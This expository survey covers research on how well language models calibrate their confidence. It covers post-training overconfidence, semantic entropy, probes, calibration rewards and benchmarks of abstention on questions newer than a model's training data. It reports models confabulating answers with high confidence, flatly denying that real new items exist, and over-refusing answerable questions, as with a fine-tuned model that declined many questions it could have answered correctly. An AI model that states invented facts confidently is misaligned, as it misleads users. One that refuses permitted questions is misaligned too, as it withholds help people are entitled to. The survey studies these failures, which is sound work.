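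Post-training and the chat format together raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but they raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.22. ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model. Without the chat format, the post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.19, so post-training caused most of the increase.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations for overconfidence from earlier research. Post-training often uses a second model to score answers, and these scoring models tend to give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. Training a model to produce preferred answers can also lower the probability it assigns to other answers, including correct ones.

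They then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer appeared in the model's turn, P(True) was 16 points higher on average. A stated percentage was 18 points higher, and a rating in words, from "very low" to "very high", was 27 points higher on a 100-point scale. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points.

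This suggests an easy correction, which is to present the model's answer as if the user had proposed it. Doing so reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged 198 to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn and 135 to 243% when they were in the user's. Putting an answer in the model's turn also raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so moving it to the user's turn works much like lowering confidence in every answer.

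### Stated confidence and the hard-easy effect

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it in the prompt, which requires no labelled data or access to the model's probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

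The average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where they got 59% right. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions, where they did very well. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It predicts the age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. When the prediction had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the real probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 81% and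 the real probability was 92%.

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model that always states 80% is 30 points overconfident on questions it gets right half the time and 15 points underconfident on questions it gets right 95% of the time. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, was close to this extreme. Its overconfidence grew by almost exactly one point for every point by which LifeEval questions became harder, so its confidence hardly changed.

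Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were much better calibrated. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models, and their overconfidence grew by only 0.17 points for each point of added difficulty. Models may have seen the life tables in training, which could make the test easier than it looks. Even so, some language models evidently do adjust their confidence as questions get harder.

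*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same effect in a different test. It compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks, and every model had a larger gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the hard tasks. The gap ranged from −3 to 41 points on the standard tasks and from 20 to 63 points on the hard ones.

In LifeEval, the prompt shows how hard a question is, since one year is a narrower target than twenty. A question about a changed fact has no such cue, so making a model more sensitive to visible difficulty would not lower its confidence in Lind.

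It can also matter when one asks for the number. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that asking for a confidence first, and for the answer in a separate prompt, significantly reduced overconfidence in three models. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared confidence before and after answering in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. (Kale calls this a "temporal" comparison, which has nothing to do with the dates of facts.)

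| ECE of stated confidence | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Models usually judged multi-step problems better after seeing their own solutions, though Claude became more overconfident about logic puzzles. Seeing the solution made almost no difference on trivia. This is expected if models answer trivia by recall, because writing the answer down gives them nothing to check it against. Questions about changed facts also mostly require recall.

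Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts had the highest confidence (84% before answering and 76% afterwards), and answers with reasoning errors had the lowest.

### Semantic entropy

Asking a question several times and comparing the answers avoids relying on the model's own judgement of them. But a simple comparison counts "Oslo" and "She was born in Oslo" as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar solved this problem in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) by grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

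$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of group *k*. The original method adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, but one can also simply count them. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Mara Lind was born:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | "Oslo" (twice), "In Oslo", "She was born in Oslo", "Lind was born in Oslo" | 0.5 |
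| Bergen | "Bergen" (twice), "She was born in Bergen" | 0.3 |
| Stockholm | "Stockholm", "In Stockholm" | 0.2 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. Counting the eight wordings as separate answers would give an entropy of 2.03, part of which would reflect only the choice of words. If all ten answers had named Oslo, the semantic entropy would be 0, however they were worded.

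The method needs labelled answers only to choose the entropy level above which to distrust an answer. It relies on the model giving different answers when it does not know the right one. That is plausible for a birthplace the model never learned, because nothing in its training favours one guessed city over another.

Now suppose someone asks the model ten times who runs the company. All ten answers name Lind, so the entropy is 0 whether or not she has resigned. If she has, the answer is out of date, but the model learned it well enough to repeat it every time. Newer versions of the method have the same limitation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and it also treats low entropy as a sign of high confidence in one answer.

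*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows mathematically that semantic entropy measures the spread of answers from one given model but leaves out the uncertainty about which model is right, given the training data. That uncertainty is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. Including it would probably not help with a changed fact, because a hundred models trained on the same documents would all have learned that Lind runs the company.

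### Probes on hidden states

A model's output might not use everything the model has computed. As it processes a text, it produces a hidden state for each word at each layer, a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property from that list. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers and squeezes it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}$$

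Here *h* is the hidden state. Training the probe adjusts the weights θ and the constant *b* but leaves the language model unchanged. Well-known probes differ mainly in what they learn from.

To build SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran short statements labelled true or false, about subjects such as cities and chemical elements, through a language model. They recorded the hidden states and trained a small neural network on them to separate the true statements from the false ones. To check that the network had learned more than facts about one subject, they tested it on a subject they had left out of training.

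Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns, Ye and colleagues published in 2022, needs no labels. It takes a yes-or-no question and creates two versions, one answered "yes" (*x*<sup>+</sup>) and one answered "no" (*x*<sup>−</sup>). It adjusts the hidden states so that the probe can't simply detect which word was used, and then looks for weights that minimize

$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2$$

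The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term prevents a probe from minimizing the loss by always giving 50%. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25. A probe can achieve a low loss by tracking any property that behaves consistently in this way, and that property may not be truth.

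Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict the semantic entropy of a question from the model's hidden states in a single pass. Training a probe requires sampling many answers to each training question, but using it afterwards adds almost no computation.

Changed facts undermine each of these designs. If the SAPLMA statements and labels date from before the cutoff, the probe learns what a true statement looked like then. The CCS loss is close to zero when "Lind runs the company" gets 0.99 and its denial gets 0.01, whether or not Lind still runs it. Even a perfect semantic entropy probe predicts low entropy for an outdated answer, because the model gives that answer consistently. Hidden states could still contain some other sign that a fact may have expired, but a probe would have to learn from examples of changed facts to find it.

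Probes can also fail when only the subject of the questions changes, and the ECE can hide this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the last layer of a small Qwen model to predict whether the model's answers to one set of questions were right. The probe's ECE was 0.12 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA and 0.81 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. It gave low confidence to the answers on both, although the model got 12% of the SimpleQA questions right and 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions. The probe's AUROC was about 0.5 on each set, so it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. Its ECE was lower on SimpleQA because most of the model's answers there were wrong.

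### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues built that probe for comparison with their main method, which trains the model itself to state better numbers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores each of them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score for factual questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence *q* after its answer and scores both:

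$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts.

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>, and otherwise it is −*q*<sup>2</sup>. The average is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

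The average score reaches its maximum, *p*<sup>2</sup>, only when the stated probability *q* equals the true probability *p*. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score.

A model could still be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. Under RLCR this earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right, given with confidence *p*, earns *p*<sup>2</sup> on average, which is never less than 0, and the answer most likely to be right earns the most.

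Another standard proper rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, doesn't prevent this. If that logarithm is added to the point for a right answer, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0, so it is the better choice. In a small guessing game, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic rule almost always gave an invalid answer, and its accuracy fell to zero, while the version trained with the Brier score reached 34%. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

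The main RLCR experiment used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Answering each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Every prompt contained eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs, and another third lacked both. On the standard version of the test, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for the usual reward, and the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

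For example, when asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, the model with the usual training gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, after writing that the name was not well known in the field.

*RL-ARC* (2026) later extended the reward, which combines correctness and Brier score, to also use the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

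The proof shows that honesty is optimal, but *p* is the probability of matching the answer key used in training. If the key dates from before the cutoff, the model does best by stating 95% for Lind, the probability that was justified then. In the training questions, the model can also see when information is missing, because no paragraph contains the answer, but it gets no such sign when a fact has changed.

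### How the methods transfer to new subjects

Damani and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same questions, so the results can be compared directly. They did all the training on HotpotQA, then tested on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
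| Usual reward, probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Usual reward, probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The separate classifier is a second copy of the language model, trained to predict whether the first copy's answers are right. The word probabilities are too high because a reasoning model usually reaches its answer while working through the problem, so it is mostly copying when it writes the answer down.

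Every method that looked well calibrated on HotpotQA was much worse elsewhere. RLCR ranked answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.69, but its ECE was seven times as high. The hard-easy effect also returned, with the RLCR model overconfident on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. The training still carried over in part, since the model's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.34, compared with 0.88 for the usual reward. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, ECE improved less on HotpotQA, from 0.36 to 0.23, and fell from 0.29 to 0.17 on the other sets.

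Kale's study tests the effect of changing the questions' language separately from the effect of changing their subject. When the models gave their confidence before answering, translating trivia questions from English into Marathi, a language of western India, barely changed GPT-5.4's ECE (from 0.195 to 0.205) and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.071 to 0.122. Native speakers then wrote 201 new questions about local events that Marathi news outlets had reported before the models' cutoffs. On these, the ECE rose to 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude, and the AUROC fell to 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing. Asking for confidence after the answer lowered the ECE to 0.287 and 0.255.

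Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the translated ones in more than subject, so thin coverage in the training data may not be the only cause. If it is the main cause, stated confidence may be similarly unreliable for facts from the last months before a cutoff, which the data also covers thinly. However, the local facts had not changed, so the errors on those questions come from missing knowledge rather than outdated answers.

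## Tests with questions newer than the training data

The local news in Kale's study predated the models' cutoffs, so the models could in principle have learned it. They could not have learned about later events, and the best response to a question about those is usually to abstain. Several research groups have measured how often models abstain on such questions. Their tests show how often a model gives a definite reply about something it has no information on, but most don't record how confident the model is, so they don't yield a calibration error.

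### Dated news questions

Pęzik and colleagues designed LLMLagBench mainly to locate cutoffs. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and checked every draft by hand. They threw out questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. This left 1,713 questions, or about seven per week.

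A language model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with a reference answer. In date order, a model's scores run fairly high for a while and then drop. To find the drop, Pęzik and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, which divides the series into stretches and looks for the division with the lowest total cost. A common version of that cost is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i \in S_j} (x_i - \bar{x}_j)^2 + \beta m$$

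where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the score on question *i*, *x̄*<sub>j</sub> is the average score in stretch *S*<sub>j</sub>, *m* is the number of breaks between stretches, and β is a fixed penalty for each break.

Suppose twelve questions get the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Treated as one stretch, they average 1, and the squared distances from that average add up to 10. With a break after the sixth question, the two averages are 1.83 and 0.17, and the squared distances add up to only 1.67. The break reduces the total by 8.33, so it is worth making if β is below that. The algorithm can make several breaks, which is why it found two apparent cutoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.

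The algorithm found at least one break for 34 models, and 22 of them refused more than 80% of the questions after their last break. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% after its last break, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model also made by Google, refused 13%.

A high refusal rate means little if the model also refuses questions it should be able to answer. Ministral 8B refused 92% of the questions after its break, but it also refused 80% of all the questions in the test. Grok-4 separated the two periods better, since its refusals rose from 6.5% before its break to 77% after it. Refusals by GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose only from 6% to 32%.

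Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models refuse less often after the cutoff, but their full results don't support this as a general rule. The two Gemma 3 models fit the pattern, since the 4-billion-parameter version refused 13% of the time and the 27-billion one 46%. However, Llama 3.1 8B refused 81% of the time, far more than the much larger GPT-OSS 120B.

Differences in training probably matter more. Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, refused nearly every question about 2025. It attempted 15 answers and got all of them wrong. The Polish project PLLuM trained a copy of this model further. On 252 questions from after its cutoff, that copy got the top score on 20, partial credit on about 27 and zero on the other 205. Pęzik and colleagues contrast these low scores with the original model's refusals. They don't report how many of the zeros were refusals, which presumably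 also score zero, but the copy clearly attempted far more answers than the original.

Many language models flag questions about events after their cutoff almost every time, but further training can weaken this tendency. The comparison doesn't show which part of PLLuM's training weakened it, since the project both added training text and repeated the post-training.

The test also makes it easy for a model to flag what it doesn't know. The prompt invites "I don't know" as an answer and tells the model not to speculate. Many of the questions contain a date. One example from Pęzik and colleagues asks whom a gunman killed outside a hotel in New York on December 4, 2024. A model can decline that question just by noticing that the date is recent.

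Some older models rarely replied "Unknown" even to questions about the distant future. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models who would hold various positions on a date in 2050 and counted only "Unknown" as correct. GPT-4o gave that reply 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B 2% of the time. Eleven of the 15 did better when the date was impossibly early, such as when asked who was US president in 1712. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models are unsure whether their knowledge is recent enough to cover a future date. Some models may also have lost points for refusals phrased differently.

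A model that usually declines questions about recent news can still rely on an old rule when a question has no date in it, though the evidence here is a single example. Llama 3.1 70B refused 86% of the dated news questions after its last break. But when Pęzik and colleagues asked it whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action, it cited older and less protective US thresholds without indicating that its information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted exactly 15 micrograms per decilitre as its limit in February 2024.

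### Questions whose answers changed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Its "Stale" category covers questions whose answers may have changed since training. It draws on FreshQA, a list of questions whose maintainers keep the answers up to date. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October 28 and December 18, 2024 versions of FreshQA and marked a question as calling for abstention if its answer had changed.

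Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95% of the questions in this category, but the way the test selects and grades questions makes this weaker evidence that the model handles changed facts well.

Questions whose answers change within 51 days are usually about something obviously temporary. One is about the current audience score of a television series on a review site. A fact that changed in March 2024 has the same new answer in both versions of FreshQA, so it counts as answerable in the test, even for a model whose data ends in December 2023. A slow-changing fact, such as who runs Mara Lind's company, would therefore rarely be in the 95%.

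The grading is also generous. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B itself, was instructed to count an approximate answer as an abstention if it came with a disclaimer about the knowledge cutoff, such as "As of my last update, the chief executive is Mara Lind." Such a disclaimer is useful to a reader, but a model can add it whenever a question contains the word "current", without knowing which answers have changed. The grader's prompt also included the label showing whether abstention was the right response. The grader agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. On a smaller sample of the questions, the same model scored 74% in the category, so the 95% may not be very stable either.

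Not every model did well. When asked which incumbent president had most recently lost a bid for re-election, OLMo 7B named "President Hillary Clinton" and said she lost in 2016.

The best-known result from this benchmark concerns reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from:

| Average over all datasets | Accuracy | Abstained when it should |
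|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| With reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| With reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Both models became slightly more accurate but abstained much less often, by 24 percentage points on average. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. In one case, s1.1 was asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall. Its reasoning stated that the question didn't give the ladder's length and tried several lengths, and the model then picked one of the four options.

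This drop is an average over many kinds of unanswerable question, most of which have nothing to do with time. The procedure may also have contributed to it, because the researchers stopped models that reached their reasoning limit by adding the words "Final Answer", which invites a definite reply. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model they ran without such interruptions, abstained 66% of the time, about as often as the ordinary models. Still, *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of invented concepts, cites newer research that also found less abstention after reasoning training.

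### Minecraft items from after the cutoff

A model may deny a question's premise instead of making up an answer or admitting that it lacks information. The boxer George Foreman died on March 21, 2025, but a model asked for the date of his death might reply that he is still alive as of 2025. Pęzik and colleagues mention this reply as one that their grader could wrongly accept, because it is reasonable given older data. None of the three benchmarks above counts premise denials separately.

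In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test around Minecraft, a video game whose developer regularly adds new creatures and items. They chose it because its wiki records when each page first appeared. They divided the wiki at March 31, 2025. In some of the tests, models could search the 2,642 older pages. They used the 170 newer pages, created between April 2025 and September 2026, only as material for questions.

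To write the questions, a language model read three random passages from the older pages and made up a short situation for a player. A program then picked a passage on a related subject from the newer pages. The model listed facts in it that the closest older passages lacked, turned one of them into a question, and attached the question to the situation. A second model checked that the older pages didn't contain the answer. The researchers reviewed all the questions and ended up with 300 that a model should decline to answer. They used the same method to make 700 questions that the older pages do answer.

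The researchers also removed any question that contained a month, a year or a word such as "new" or "recently". A simple program that used only the phrasing could then barely separate the two groups (AUROC 0.57). It reached 0.80 when it also used the names of the items, so the main clue is an unfamiliar name. The researchers left out older pages that had since changed, so the test covers new things but not changed facts.

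One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The game's developer introduced the item in July 2025, and the correct answer is 4. The responses show the three outcomes that Thakur and colleagues distinguish:

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. It noted that the wiki pages it had received listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and that it would need to know if copper horse armor exists.
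- Qwen3 32B denied the premise. It stated that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0 points, then offered the value for golden armor instead.
- Llama 3.3 70B, which had no wiki pages to look at, confabulated. It answered 8 points.

Only the first response counts as a correct abstention. A response that denies the premise and then guesses still counts as a denial. If a response admits the information is missing but still answers, it counts as an answer. This makes Thakur and colleagues' grading of disclaimers stricter than Kirichenko and colleagues'.

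### Why a premise denial is overconfident

Minecraft had no copper horse armor in March 2025, and Qwen3's training data may well have supported that statement. But the player is asking about the game at the time of the question, and a statement that an item doesn't exist can become outdated, just as the name of a chief executive can.

The question itself is also evidence. Take 100 plausible items that a model has no record of, and suppose that the developer adds one of them in the 18 months after the cutoff. Suppose also that players ask 200 questions about the real item for every one they ask about each imaginary item. The real item then gets 200 questions and the other 99 items get 99 between them, so 67% of the questions are about something that exists. A model that flatly denies the existence of every unknown item is right only 33% of the time, although each denial would have been correct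 on the day of the cutoff. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

A denial can turn out to be right if the player misremembered a name, but it still isn't calibrated, because the model couldn't distinguish this case from the others and expressed the same certainty in all of them. Thakur and colleagues ask whether the model has enough information to justify the claim, even when the claim is correct. The reply "I have no record of that item" would be justified in every case.

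A person who has just read about copper horse armor will probably notice that the model is out of date, but Thakur and colleagues point out that an AI agent using the answer as one step in a longer task may not. Chatbots have denied real news events in the same way.

Every item in the test is real, so the test can't measure how well calibrated denials are in general. The researchers removed 21 malformed draft questions, including some about items that don't exist, such as steel. A test would need questions about both imaginary and new things to measure whether a model denies the imaginary ones more often.

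### The effect of retrieval

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models. They ran 13 of them twice, with and without "thinking", the written reasoning that some models can switch on or off, which gave 40 combinations. Each combination answered every question from memory, then with five passages from the older wiki pages, and then with the option to request up to two more rounds of search. The average results were:

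| | From memory | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Accuracy on the 700 answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Working from memory, models were almost twice as likely to deny that an item existed as to admit that they didn't know. About half the time they did neither and answered the question. A few of those answers were right, because a new copper tool may work much like an old iron one.

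A single search more than tripled the rate of abstention, even though none of the pages contained the answer. The increase was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 combinations. A likely reason is that the model can check the question against the passages, such as a list of horse armors that doesn't include copper. From memory, it can only roughly estimate what information it has. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, 97% compared with 91%, so the increase in abstention wasn't simply due to greater caution.

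Further searches undid part of the gain. They significantly lowered abstention in 30 combinations and added less than one point of accuracy. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B had to name the types of a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, which has twelve. From memory, it invented three types. After one search, it abstained. After more searches, it found a page on an older creature, the Magma Cube. It then stated that the Magma Cube was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube and gave the Magma Cube's three sizes as its answer.

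Some of the decline may come just from retrieving more text. For 11 models, Thakur and colleagues also tried a single search that returned ten passages instead of five. Abstention fell from 56.8% to 51.7%; it was 44.9% with repeated searches. More passages probably make it more likely that one looks close enough to use. The prompt for repeated searches may add to this, since it asks the model whether it has enough information to answer but not whether it should answer at all.

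### Thinking, size and release date

Without retrieval, turning thinking on significantly lowered abstention in 8 of the 13 models and raised it in none. The average drop was 14 points. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstention fell from 45% to 7%. Premise denials replaced more than half of the lost abstentions, and answers replaced the rest. Across all 13 models, 372 responses changed from abstention to denial and 51 changed the other way.

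With one search, thinking raised abstention by about 12 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by about 12 in the other seven, so the average effect was close to zero.

Larger models were more accurate on the answerable questions, but neither size nor release date was significantly linked to abstention. The commercial models among the 27 tested were all smaller versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so these results may not hold for the largest models available.

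The findings on thinking and release date depend on how denials are counted. If a denial counts as a successful refusal, thinking no longer lowers the rate, which changes by +1.9 points on average, with significant increases in five models and decreases in three. Newer models then do significantly better than older ones, with a correlation of 0.47 between release month and the rate. Newer models therefore decline these questions more often, but many of them do so by denying that the item exists. Counting denials as refusals is reasonable if the only aim is to avoid invented facts, but it is a poor measure of whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. The benefit of one search and the harm from further ones appear under both counts.

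The same models can look very different on the two kinds of question. This table compares refusals of news questions after the last break with abstention on the Minecraft questions without retrieval:

| | News questions | Minecraft questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 45% (7% with thinking) |
| Command A | 97% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 32% | 2% |
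| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 26% |

Both prompts told the model to say so if it didn't know the answer. The most obvious difference between the tests is that many news questions contain a date and no Minecraft question does. If that is the main reason the model refused news questions more often, much of the refusal on those questions comes from recognizing late dates and not from noticing missing knowledge. But the Minecraft prompt also told the model that it was an expert on the game's wiki, which may have encouraged it to answer, and the news test may have counted some denials as refusals.

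### Models trained to abstain

Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. With one search, Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. The original model was 43% accurate on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, so the training had suppressed many correct answers. A larger version showed the same pattern. However, Trust-Align's developers trained it to answer only from the documents provided, whereas this test also allows answers from memory.

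Abstain-R1 3B did better, with 88% abstention and 73% of answerable questions attempted. Much of this came from its special prompt, since the original model reached 76% on both measures with the same prompt and no extra training. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate and attempted 79% of the answerable questions. None of the three fine-tuned models achieved a clearly better trade-off than ordinary models.

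Telling models to answer only from the retrieved text has a similar drawback. In a smaller experiment with one passage per question, models given this instruction declined 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33 to 78% of the answerable ones. With the normal prompt, they declined 5 to 19% of the answerable ones.

### How far the Minecraft results go

All of these questions come from one game with an unusually well-kept wiki. Language models wrote the questions, checked them and labelled the responses, and some of these models were also tested. The labels seem generally sound. Three people independently labelled 70 responses, and the automatic label matched the majority on 96% of them. Most disagreements were about responses that first said the answer was missing and then denied that the item existed.

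Some developers, including Qwen's, don't publish a cutoff, so their models might have seen the newer wiki pages in training. Thakur and colleagues checked this by scoring models' answers from memory to the 300 unanswerable questions. GPT-OSS 120B, whose stated cutoff is June 2024, scored 19.8%, and it must have done so by guessing from older rules of the game. No model without a published cutoff scored higher, so there is no sign that any of them had learned the new pages. *FutureBench* (2026) also doesn't rely on dates alone. Its 1,802 newest questions concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, and it first tests which of them each model can answer without documents.

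The most important limit for explaining overconfidence is that the prompt never mentioned that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Thakur and colleagues have not tested whether mentioning this would reduce denials, but a result from Kirichenko and colleagues suggests it might. They wrote a longer system prompt that gave the model a cutoff of December 2023 and allowed it to mention that date to the user, and both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often. But the same prompt also included instructions not to guess and to question false assumptions, so we can't tell whether the date caused the increase.

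## Forecasting studies of confidence about future events

Forecasting studies, unlike most of the tests above, record how sure a model is. In these studies, the model estimates how likely events after its training cutoff are, so it can't have memorised the outcomes.

The wording of these questions usually makes clear that the answer is a prediction. Suppose a model's data ends in 2023. The question "Who will run the company in mid-2025?" can prompt the model to take into account how often company heads leave. "Who runs the company?", asked in mid-2025, requires the same estimate, which the earlier calculation put at about 70% for Mara Lind, but it looks like a request for a known fact. A model could be good at forecasting and still answer the second question as if it didn't require a forecast. None of the studies in this section includes the same question in both forms.

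### The Brier score

Forecasting studies often report the Brier score, the squared penalty that RLCR uses in training. It is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability given to event *i*, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 50% for every event scores 0.25.

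Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score also penalises a forecaster who can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.24.

### Prediction-market questions

Kalshi is a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) built a test called KalshiBench from 300 of Kalshi's yes-or-no questions, which cover sports, politics, entertainment and other subjects. All 300 resolved in October or November 2025, after the training cutoffs Nel lists for five models, although stated cutoffs can be off by months.

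Each model answered "yes" or "no" and gave a number from 0 to 100 for how likely "yes" was. The prompt included instructions to consider base rates and to be calibrated. The correct answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence in its answer | Wrong when over 90% confident | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
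| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% | 0.120 | 0.227 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% | 0.297 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% | 0.395 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% | 0.284 | 0.339 |

All five models were overconfident. Claude's average confidence was about 5 points above its accuracy, and the gap for the others was 9 to 16 points. A calibrated model that is over 90% confident should be wrong less than 10% of the time, but these models were wrong 15 to 32% of the time. (DeepSeek's 15% comes from fewer than 50 answers.)

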